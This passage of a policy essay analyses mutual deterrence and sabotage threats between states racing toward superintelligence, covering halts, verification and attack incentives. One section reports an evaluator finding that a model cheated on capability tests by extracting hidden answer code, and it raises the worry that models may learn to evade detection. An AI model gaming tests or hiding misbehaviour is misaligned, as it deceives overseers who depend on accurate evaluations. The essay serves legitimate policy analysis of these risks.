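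The bolder state's view of its rival's motives affects this calculation. Suppose it would lose 100 by halting if the rival is pursuing containment and nothing if the rival is sincerely afraid. Before the one-sided demand, it puts the chance of containment at 60 percent, so it expects to lose 60 by halting and would do so if it put the chance of an attack above 63 percent. After the demand, it puts the chance of containment at 73 percent and would halt only if it put the chance of an attack above 70 percent. The demand therefore weakens the threat behind it, unless it also raises the bolder state's estimate of the chance of an attack by at least 7 percentage points.

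### Hardening, and the attack it may provoke

A bolder state that refuses to halt will try to protect its project. Suppose it disperses its data centres and improves its security until an attack has only a 20 percent chance of working, down from 50 percent. The cautious state would still lose 100 by attacking, so an attack now makes sense only if its expected loss from the project exceeds 500. That loss reaches 500 when c is 100, where the cautious state puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. The added protection has therefore raised the cautious state's threshold for attacking from 70 to 100, above the 82 at which the bolder state would stop anyway. The bolder state can continue to 82, where the cautious state sees a 32 percent chance of catastrophe but would still not gain by attacking.

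The period before the hardening is complete could be very dangerous. If the cautious state expects its rival to reach 82, it expects to lose 320 from the project. Attacking, whether now or later, would itself bring a loss of 100. An immediate attack would prevent half of the expected loss on average, or 160, while a later one would prevent only a fifth, or 64. The cautious state therefore does better to attack now, even if the project is still well below 70. The bolder state can make the same calculation, so it has good reason to harden its project quickly and in secret.

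### How a threat can raise the bolder state's own limit

A bolder state can also respond by speeding up, in the hope of passing 70 before its rival is ready to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for making AI pursue the goals people intend. They also think it would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. They see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

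The threat might even persuade the bolder state to accept more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

In the illustration, the bolder state's danger threshold is 82 because it gains 20 from another round of development. If the threat convinced that state that its rival meant to dominate it, it might value another round at 100. It would then stop only when its expected loss from catastrophe reached 100, which happens when c is 90. At that level, it would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and the cautious state would put it at 40 percent. A threat intended to hold the bolder state at 70 would have raised that state's own threshold from 82 to 90.

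### Self-defence or coercion

In a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that threats of sabotage are coercive. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the three also feared that poor intelligence about a rival's progress would lead to premature attacks. They objected that halting would harm a state as much as an attack would. Mistrust strengthens this objection, because a state that expects to lose its position as well as its programme has even less reason to halt.

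Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence. This is a good answer if the bolder state is seeking dominance, but if it believes it is doing ordinary research and will stop at 82, the reply is likely to sound to it like Acheson's remark about the guilty.

They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, the bolder state would find its rival's fear easier to believe, and its initial confidence that the fear is real might be well above the 40 percent in the illustration. However, a government that issued threats before opinion had changed would face the full suspicion that it was trying to contain its rival.

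Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that the race itself creates. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack early even if no one had proposed a system of deterrence. This argument has some force, because if the bolder state already assumes that its rival is preparing sabotage, an open threat may not make it much more suspicious. But it would still matter whether the threat came with a demand that only one side halt.

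### Whether hardening reveals hostile intent

Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to be slow and expensive. In the illustration, a bolder state would halt at 70 without protection. Reaching 82 instead is worth 50 to it, so if it trusts its rival, it would pay up to 50 for protection. If it distrusted its rival and expected to lose another 50 by halting, it would pay up to 100. The cost of hardening may therefore deter a trusting state but not a suspicious one.

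Their other claim, that a state reveals hostile intent by hardening its project, is weaker, because a peaceful state that feared an attack would also want to protect its laboratories. Jervis writes that some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, since a less vulnerable rival would be easier to cooperate with. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They hope to deter conflict over AI by making the systems and industries that AI depends on more resilient.

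The comparison with missiles is limited because a hardened silo protects a weapon that deters by surviving an attack, while a hardened data centre may protect the very project that the other side fears. Jervis himself accepted that a state could shield itself while acting against its rival's interests. Hardening would be more reassuring if it covered ordinary AI services and left the most dangerous research exposed, but the two may share the same buildings.

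### A frightened rival or an ambitious one

A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts the spiral model with the deterrence model. Both explain wars as the result of a state wrongly expecting a policy to make its rival comply. In the spiral model, the state threatens a rival that is mainly afraid and makes it more hostile, while in the deterrence model, it makes concessions to an ambitious rival and encourages it to demand more. Jervis concluded in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that Cold War scholars who favoured one view or the other differed chiefly in what they thought the Soviet Union wanted. Supporters and critics of AI threats may likewise be making different assumptions about what the bolder state wants.

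Better understanding would not end every conflict over AI. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish spirals fueled by misperception from tragic ones that arise from real competition for security. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, two governments could understand each other's motives perfectly and still have reason to fear each other's projects. Proof that the cautious state was sincere would make halting less risky for the bolder state, but halting would still be unsafe if the cautious state kept building.

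Europe between the world wars offers examples of both mistakes. After 1918, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, kept a larger army and moved quickly to counter German assertiveness. Jervis thinks that France may have provoked a spiral of hostility in the 1920s by doing so. The British, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War, assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany acting out of fear, but it helped to destroy Europe.

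## The case that threats work only when the threatening state holds back too

A bolder state that suspects its rival of trying to contain it doubts that the rival's fear is real and expects to lose ground by halting. The cautious state could ease both worries by stopping at the limit it sets for its rival. In the illustration, it would offer to stop at 70 as well, let the bolder state's inspectors confirm that it had stopped, and threaten an attack only if the bolder state went further anyway. On this view, threats provoke a race mainly when the state making them keeps building.

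In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe mutual deterrence similarly. They do not count MAIM as racing, because two states that deter each other both slow down. But if the bolder state cannot threaten its rival in return, the rival slows down only if it chooses to.

### What the assurance has to cover

The cautious state has to promise not to attack a project that stays below 70, not to demand a halt at 60 later, and not to use the pause to get ahead.

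Holding back on AI does little to make the cautious state's promise not to attack more believable, because that state still has the weapons it threatens to use. It does more to ease the other state's fear of new demands, since a lower limit would now restrict the cautious state too. It helps most with the fear of losing ground, because a cautious state that has stopped is not getting ahead. A reputation for restraint would also help. Patell and Guest note that others more readily believe a state with such a reputation, and that it has more to lose by breaking its word.

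### What a matched halt would reveal about motive

A one-sided demand lowered the bolder state's estimate of the chance that its rival was frightened from 40 to 27 percent. Suppose the cautious state instead proposes that both states halt and accept inspection. A frightened rival might make this offer half the time, and a rival pursuing containment 5 percent of the time. In 100 cases, 40 rivals would be frightened, and 20 of them would make the offer. The other 60 would be pursuing containment, and 3 of them would make it. Since 20 of the 23 offers would come from frightened rivals, the bolder state should raise its estimate from 40 to 87 percent.

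The offer is informative because a frightened state gives up less by making it than a state pursuing containment does. The cautious state's own danger threshold is 52, so if its fear is real, it gives up only work it would rather not do by promising to stop at 70. A state pursuing containment would give up the lead it wanted and would also have to open its laboratories. A frightened state might still not make the offer, perhaps because it expected the bolder state to cheat.

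This change in belief makes the threat more effective. After the one-sided demand, the bolder state would halt only if it put the chance of an attack above 70 percent. After the matched offer, it puts the chance that its rival is bent on containment at 13 percent. If the rival is, the bolder state would lose 100 by halting, so its expected loss from containment is 13, and it would halt if it put the chance of an attack above 63/175, or 36 percent. If inspection were reliable, even a rival bent on containment could not pull ahead during the halt, and this threshold would fall towards the original 29 percent.

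The 5 percent figure is the weakest of these assumptions. If a rival pursuing containment made the offer 25 percent of the time, the bolder state's belief would rise only to 57 percent.

A rival pursuing containment might well offer to hold back too if the terms suited it. Suppose the cautious state has reached a level of 50 and the bolder state 38. A freeze at present levels would preserve the cautious state's lead, so a rival pursuing containment would gladly propose one. A ceiling of 70 for both would let the bolder state catch up, so proposing it would be better evidence that the cautious state fears the danger. If the cautious state were behind, a freeze would be the more convincing offer.

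### If both states see the danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that two well-informed states would only need to trust each other to avoid a race to superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

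In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. They set the payoff for racing alone so low because they think it would risk a war with other powers and the loss of control over the AI system. They also think that even if it succeeded, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

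Let r be a state's confidence that its rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10r on average, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is therefore better when r is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find a trust dilemma, but they value mutual restraint at 5 and racing alone at 3. With their payoffs, r has to exceed 33 percent. They warn against putting much weight on anything but the order of the numbers, so neither percentage is an estimate for real governments.

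Katzke and Futerman's argument does not require states to care about humanity as a whole. In their example, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a runaway American one, it will go ahead. It would hold back if it trusted Chinese restraint enough to put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

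The argument assumes that both states are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman assume this to show that supporters of a race are wrong on their own terms. But the assumption rules out the disagreement that makes threats necessary. The bolder state in the illustration sees no risk of catastrophe below 80, so if it also expects to gain by passing 70 alone, it will want to do so however much it trusts its rival.

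### If only one state sees the danger

Abraham and colleagues built a model that can produce either kind of dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, to represent the added risk. They are equally likely to be first if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

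A country that accelerates alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected gain. If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, a normal pace is stable as long as each expects the other to keep to it.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, so accelerating alone adds 20. In the original model the states agree about the risk, but here the cautious state estimates c at 30 and the bolder state estimates it at 10. The bolder state accelerates whatever its rival does. The cautious state then accelerates too, because it will bear the 30 either way and would otherwise fall behind. Without threats, the bolder state's estimate of the risk determines what both states do.

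Yet even the bolder state would prefer a matched halt to this result. By its own estimate, it gets 60 if both keep to a normal pace and 50 if both accelerate. The difficulty is that it gets 70 if it accelerates alone, and only 30 if it holds back while its rival accelerates. A threat of attack makes accelerating less attractive, and its effect depends on what the cautious state is doing:

| Expected cost of the threat to a bolder state that accelerates | If the cautious state holds back | If the cautious state accelerates |
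|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accelerates (65 against 60) | Accelerates (45 against 30) |
| 15 | Holds back (55 against 60) | Accelerates (35 against 30) |
| 25 | Holds back (45 against 60) | Holds back (25 against 30) |

When a threat's expected harm to the bolder state is between 10 and 20, the threat works only if the cautious state holds back too. A milder threat fails even then, and a harsher one works whatever the cautious state does. The claim that threats work only when the threatening state holds back is therefore true within this range but too strong in general. If the expected harm is 15 and the bolder state is unsure what its rival is doing, it holds back when it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival is holding back too.

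This version of the argument requires less agreement than a trust dilemma does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence can work only if governments already believe that their adversaries regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to decisive advantage. The bolder state has to know that its rival holds this opinion, but does not have to share it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the danger in nuclear crises that somebody "doesn't get the word".

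A state could also threaten to start racing again itself, which is milder than threatening an attack. Abraham and colleagues study this threat with a model in which the countries choose their pace in each of many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Suppose each round without AGI gives a country a payoff of 4 if both keep to a normal pace, 2 if both accelerate, and 6 if it alone accelerates. With the other figures unchanged, the threat of permanent racing restrains the bolder state only if each round has less than a 50 percent chance of producing AGI. Once AGI seems close, the bolder state can hope to reach it before the punishment does it much harm.

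*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a model in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but both end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI. If he is right, states may keep carrying out their threats without ever settling on a limit.

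### Promising not to dominate

A leading state that would not stop building AI could instead promise not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest examine this kind of restraint for the United States. They define it as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They do not cover refraining from building such AI. Their measures therefore address the fear of domination, but would not reassure a government that expected the Americans to lose control of their AI.

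A leading state cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. In Patell and Guest's model, a state on course for a decisive advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell which must decide whether to attack first. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding this attack, because it can go on to dominate everyone. It will spend any amount that a restrained state would, so the rival cannot use spending to tell them apart.

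A penalty for breaking the promise can do better if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Then even an aggressive state keeps its promise, and the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. But the gain could be enormous, and a fine that looks huge today might do little to deter a country that AI had made vastly richer.

Governments also change their minds or lose office, so a restrained leader may turn aggressive after gaining the advantage. In the model, a rival that would lose 100 in a war and 1000 under foreign domination attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of this happening.

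Patell and Guest discuss measures that range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that does not yet exist:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises to respect other countries' sovereignty | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | A dominant state might not care about its reputation |
| Rules for AI systems that tell them to respect sovereignty | They show intent and make misuse harder | Developers cannot yet make AI follow such rules reliably |
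| Officials with a record of restraint | Their careers are evidence of present intentions | Power may change them, or successors may differ |
| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | Similar bills have failed, and covert action might escape the rule |
| Chips housed in a foreign country | The host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word | The leader might take them back by force |
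| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | The leader could not use them to strike first | Rivals would have to check them and rule out other weapons |
| A mechanism that disables key assets after a first strike | Punishment would follow automatically | A false alarm could be disastrous |

They consider the last three speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything so drastic today. More modest steps can also backfire. For example, greater openness about secret weapons programmes might reveal that new AI-derived weapons were on the way.

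Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, or whether Washington would use it to destroy other states. Several modest measures together might then keep the rival from becoming afraid enough to start a war.

Such promises would reduce what a bolder state stood to lose by halting. They are still a poor substitute for an effective matched halt, which would keep the leader from gaining the power to break its word. That would restrain even a government that agreed to the halt insincerely.

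### Holding back from attack instead

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to take pre-emptive action against each other's AI progress, which would allow both to keep building. He thinks there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so he also proposes better intelligence about rival programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes dispersing data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing the public for disruption. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also does not limit the pace of AI development.

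Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, because neither superpower could gain by striking first in the Cold War, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He accepts that leaders might be tempted to attack if they thought a decisive threshold lay ahead.

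His plan would remove one reason for the bolder state to suspect containment, but it would also remove the binding line. In the illustration, the bolder state would continue to 82, where the cautious state estimates a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Resilience could limit the harm from terrorists or a contained accident, but it would probably do little against an AI that nobody could control. The plan's parts may also conflict if both countries adopt them, because each would want to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding and dispersing its own.

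### Whether a matched halt could work in practice

The bolder state would gain little from a halt it could not check. Patell and Guest explain that to verify a rival's restraint, a government must examine the AI systems it knows about and rule out hidden ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Inspectors could also learn military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that governments have often preferred an arms race to that risk. They are more optimistic about verifying limits on superintelligence because they expect it to require exceptionally large data centres, distinct from most civilian ones. They concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

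Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that goodwill could fill the gap. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Before accepting any halt, a government that took this view would want a way to detect violations and a way to stop them. Inspection might detect them and the threat of sabotage might stop them, which is a reason to combine restraint with threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think the two could complement each other, with deterrence buying time for cooperation, but they warn that a hostile enough form of deterrence could destroy that cooperation.

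A halt could also cause the cautious state to lose its lead. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that holds back while its rival secretly accelerates has only a 25 percent chance of being first. A third country outside the arrangement might overtake both. A state that is truly afraid has less to lose from a halt, because it would stop at 52 anyway and eventually lose its lead to any rival that continued. A matched halt at least keeps that rival below 70. The two states would still compete in everything the halt did not cover. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, advises Washington to manage rivalry and coordination together rather than choose "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

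Finally, the bolder state may read restraint as weakness. Suppose the matched offer makes its rival seem timid, so the bolder state lowers its estimate of the chance of an attack from 60 percent to 45 percent. It would still halt, because its greater trust means any chance above 36 percent is enough. If its estimate fell to 30 percent, it would continue past 70. The cautious state therefore has to show that it would still attack a rival that broke the halt.

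## Whether a threat to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI project is believable

A cautious state will find it hard to show that it would really attack a nuclear-armed rival. In the illustration, the bolder state estimates the chance of an attack if its project passed 70, which depends on whether the cautious state would notice and then be able and willing to act. If the bolder state thinks its rival would notice half the time and attack on half of those occasions, it expects a 25 percent chance of attack. It stops only when the chance is above 29 percent, so it would continue even if it trusted its rival completely.

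David Abecassis sets out a checklist for threats of this kind in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The checklist has seven conditions:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
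4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain by going ahead.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis gives the example of American efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but an invasion would clearly cross the line, and everyone would see it. A state trying to stop a foreign AI project could not count on having such a clear line or on seeing its rival cross it.

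### Gradual progress towards a line

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that a government that waited until a rival was using automated researchers would be reacting as late as possible. The same systems might write ordinary software one month and a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal soon after, so the government would need to monitor its rival extremely well and respond very quickly.

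He shares Delaney's concern about salami-slicing, because AI speeds up AI research a little more with each new model. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already have begun, with AI coding agents doing work for AI engineers. Suppose AI systems do 30 percent of a laboratory's research, and their share grows by 5 percentage points every quarter. A government that had tolerated 60 percent would struggle to explain why 65 percent justified an attack.

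A cautious state could draw the line earlier, such as at developing a model that could run a recursion. But a model built to program better would probably be better at AI research too, so the line would cover a great deal of ordinary work. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They also keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools. Abecassis points out that a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly through spies' reports of what the developers believed.

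The line is easier to communicate than to monitor. A government can announce that it will not accept fully automated AI research, and its rival will have a fair idea of what that means. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that governments could refine the line through official and unofficial talks. Talks would help them agree on what counts as a violation, but they would still need a way to detect violations.

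### What a rival can see from outside

Jason Ross Arnold examines the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

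Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it, and that each country would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. China may have the easier task because security at American laboratories is lax. American agencies can study the models that Chinese firms publish openly, but would probably find it harder to infiltrate the firms. Spying could make matters worse, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread reports that its AI was less advanced than it was.

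Even an evaluator working with the developer may be unable to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

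The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If two governments had agreed not to build models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under the limit by the standard method and over it by either of the others.

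METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, and still could not settle on a number. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less access, so it could hardly expect to do better. Even without a number, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A rival might manage a similarly rough judgement of the danger for a model far below the line. It would have most trouble with a model near the line, which is when it would have to decide whether to attack.

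A cautious state that feared loss of control would also struggle to tell whether a rival's model was safe. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's bad behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a rival government is very unlikely to get.

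### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly concluding that China was surging ahead in AI. The United States might also miss a new model design that put China ahead.

Suppose one foreign project in twenty has secretly passed 70, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 80 percent of those projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Among 100 projects, they would raise about 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so only about 30 percent of alarms would be correct.

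In the illustration, the cautious state loses 100 by attacking, and the attack has an even chance of working. The state expects to lose 320 if its rival's project goes on to 82. It should attack only if it is more than 62.5 percent sure that the project is dangerous, so an alarm that is right 30 percent of the time would not justify an attack. A bolder state that knew this could pass 70 without much fear of attack.

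But if the cautious state feared foreign domination enough to put its loss at 1000, it would attack whenever it was more than 20 percent sure. It would attack after every alarm, and about 70 percent of its targets would be harmless. Poor visibility can therefore make a calm government's threats less believable and a desperate government more dangerous.

In September 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report produced with the help of AI misidentified it and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Senior officials discovered the error before the interception took place. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية* summarises an analysis of the case from the American magazine *The National Interest*. The capabilities of a foreign AI model are much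 harder to identify than a ship. According to the analysis, private firms built more than 90 percent of the leading models in 2025, which makes it harder for governments to measure what any country can do.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a long, ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. She thinks faster development could stabilize relations by bringing clarity sooner. That might help two governments that feared only each other, but a government that feared losing control of AI would get this clarity through the development it was trying to prevent.

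Superintelligence Strategy proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state that needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed a line cannot make a convincing threat about that line before it has them. It could threaten something else the rival values, but the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence would give them one. Their argument works best if the cautious state can already see enough to make its first threat believable.

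### Whether an attack would stop the work

Abecassis distinguishes two ways to deter a rival. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that the forbidden step will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make it worse off even if the step succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, because competitors are expected to disable a dangerous project before it is finished.

He doubts that sabotage could do this reliably. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Damaged equipment would take longer to repair, but an attack might reach only a small part of it. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The attack succeeded, but he says it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

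If sabotage disabled 11 percent of the chips in a data centre and the rest kept working normally, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. Chips differ from centrifuges, so the real share could be much higher or lower. But Abecassis expects that an AI project would often use different types of equipment belonging to different operators, and that an operator who noticed an attack could switch machines off before it spread.

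An open military attack would face a similar problem of scale. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

In two role-playing exercises about superintelligence that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development altogether, though he admits that the sample is small. These games and Root's model, in which the two countries also end up sabotaging each other, make covert action seem quite likely but give less reason to think it would stop a rival's project.

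Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident because they consider data centres very exposed and believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. However, Iran was already at war, and neither host country had nuclear weapons. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but not that a government would start a war with a nuclear power to destroy them.

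Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about how exposed data centres are even if Abecassis is right about delay. A cautious state could keep a project below the limit by attacking repeatedly, each time before the developers had recovered from the last attack. It would have to continue for as long as its rival kept trying, and each attack would give the rival more reason to retaliate.

### Whether a government would take the risk

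Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Data centres host shopping sites and hospital records as well as AI research, and superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility.

Wildeford and Delaney likewise argue that governments regard training an AI model as a legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Leaders would have to be extremely confident that AI could bring dominance before they changed this view. When Wildeford and Delaney were writing in 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models, so its leaders had some reason to think they could keep up without a war.

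Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand what is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability if AI research suddenly accelerated. Stealing a rival's model would narrow that gap, so it would be an alternative to attacking the rival's project. But theft would not help a government that feared loss of control, because there would then be two copies of the dangerous system.

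Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the target can deter the attack. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use such American warnings to show that a vague threat can work. But the same warnings would make China hesitate to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project. Its leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

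In the illustration, a small risk of nuclear war is enough to make the threat ineffective. If such a war would be as bad for the cautious state as an AI catastrophe, a loss of 1000, and an attack has a 5 percent chance of starting one, the expected loss from attacking rises from 100 to 150. The cautious state's action threshold then rises from 70 to 80. At 6 percent, the threshold reaches 82, where the bolder state would stop anyway, so the threat has no effect.

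The risk of nuclear war would also frighten the bolder state. If it too would lose 1000 in such a war, a 5 percent chance of war raises its expected loss if attacked from 150 to 200, so it would take the threat more seriously if it thought the cautious state might attack. Nuclear weapons therefore make an attack less likely but more frightening, and they weaken the threat overall if the cautious state's reluctance grows faster than its rival's fear.

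Rendall and colleagues allow an important exception. They think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation quickly produced a more capable one.

If they are right, the threat becomes believable only shortly before it is too late to carry out. A government would have the will to act once it could see an intelligence explosion, but by then it might have very little time. The threat would probably set the limit near the start of the explosion, well above the level the cautious state considers dangerous. That limit would hardly constrain a bolder state that advanced slowly and never had an obvious explosion.

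Even then, the bolder state's gains might not frighten every rival enough to fight. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent adversary. Delaney also thinks a nuclear deterrent would probably survive. If China's leaders agreed, they would have less reason to fight over an American lead. But their arsenal would not protect them from an AI that nobody controlled, so a government that feared loss of control might still want to act.

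### The beliefs that make an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash, the RAND researchers whose framework lists the pressures for and against preventive war, examine three scenarios in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect AI to bring:

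- explosive growth;
- decisive military advantages;
- rapid change;
- a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

A leader who rejected even one of these beliefs would have less reason to attack. If change were slow, there would be time to negotiate or catch up, and if a first-mover's advantage soon faded, a country could accept coming second. All four beliefs concern power rather than loss of control, so a government might be very afraid of a runaway AI and still hold few of the beliefs that would make its threats convincing.

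*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is in tension with the usual account of MAIM, in which the state that is behind threatens the leader. It suggests that a cautious state's threats would be more believable if it were ahead than if it were behind. But a leader's threats also raise more suspicion that it is trying to contain its rival, so the bolder state might believe a threat and still refuse to comply.

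RAND's role-playing exercises also suggest that leaders' beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a scenario in which American officials learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Participants discussed the crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended what the president should do. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to achieve it wanted a more aggressive response.

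RAND has since developed Breakwater, a game that deals directly with preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses. They may help researchers decide what to study, but they do not provide odds of a real attack. Players in any such game also know that they will not face real retaliation.

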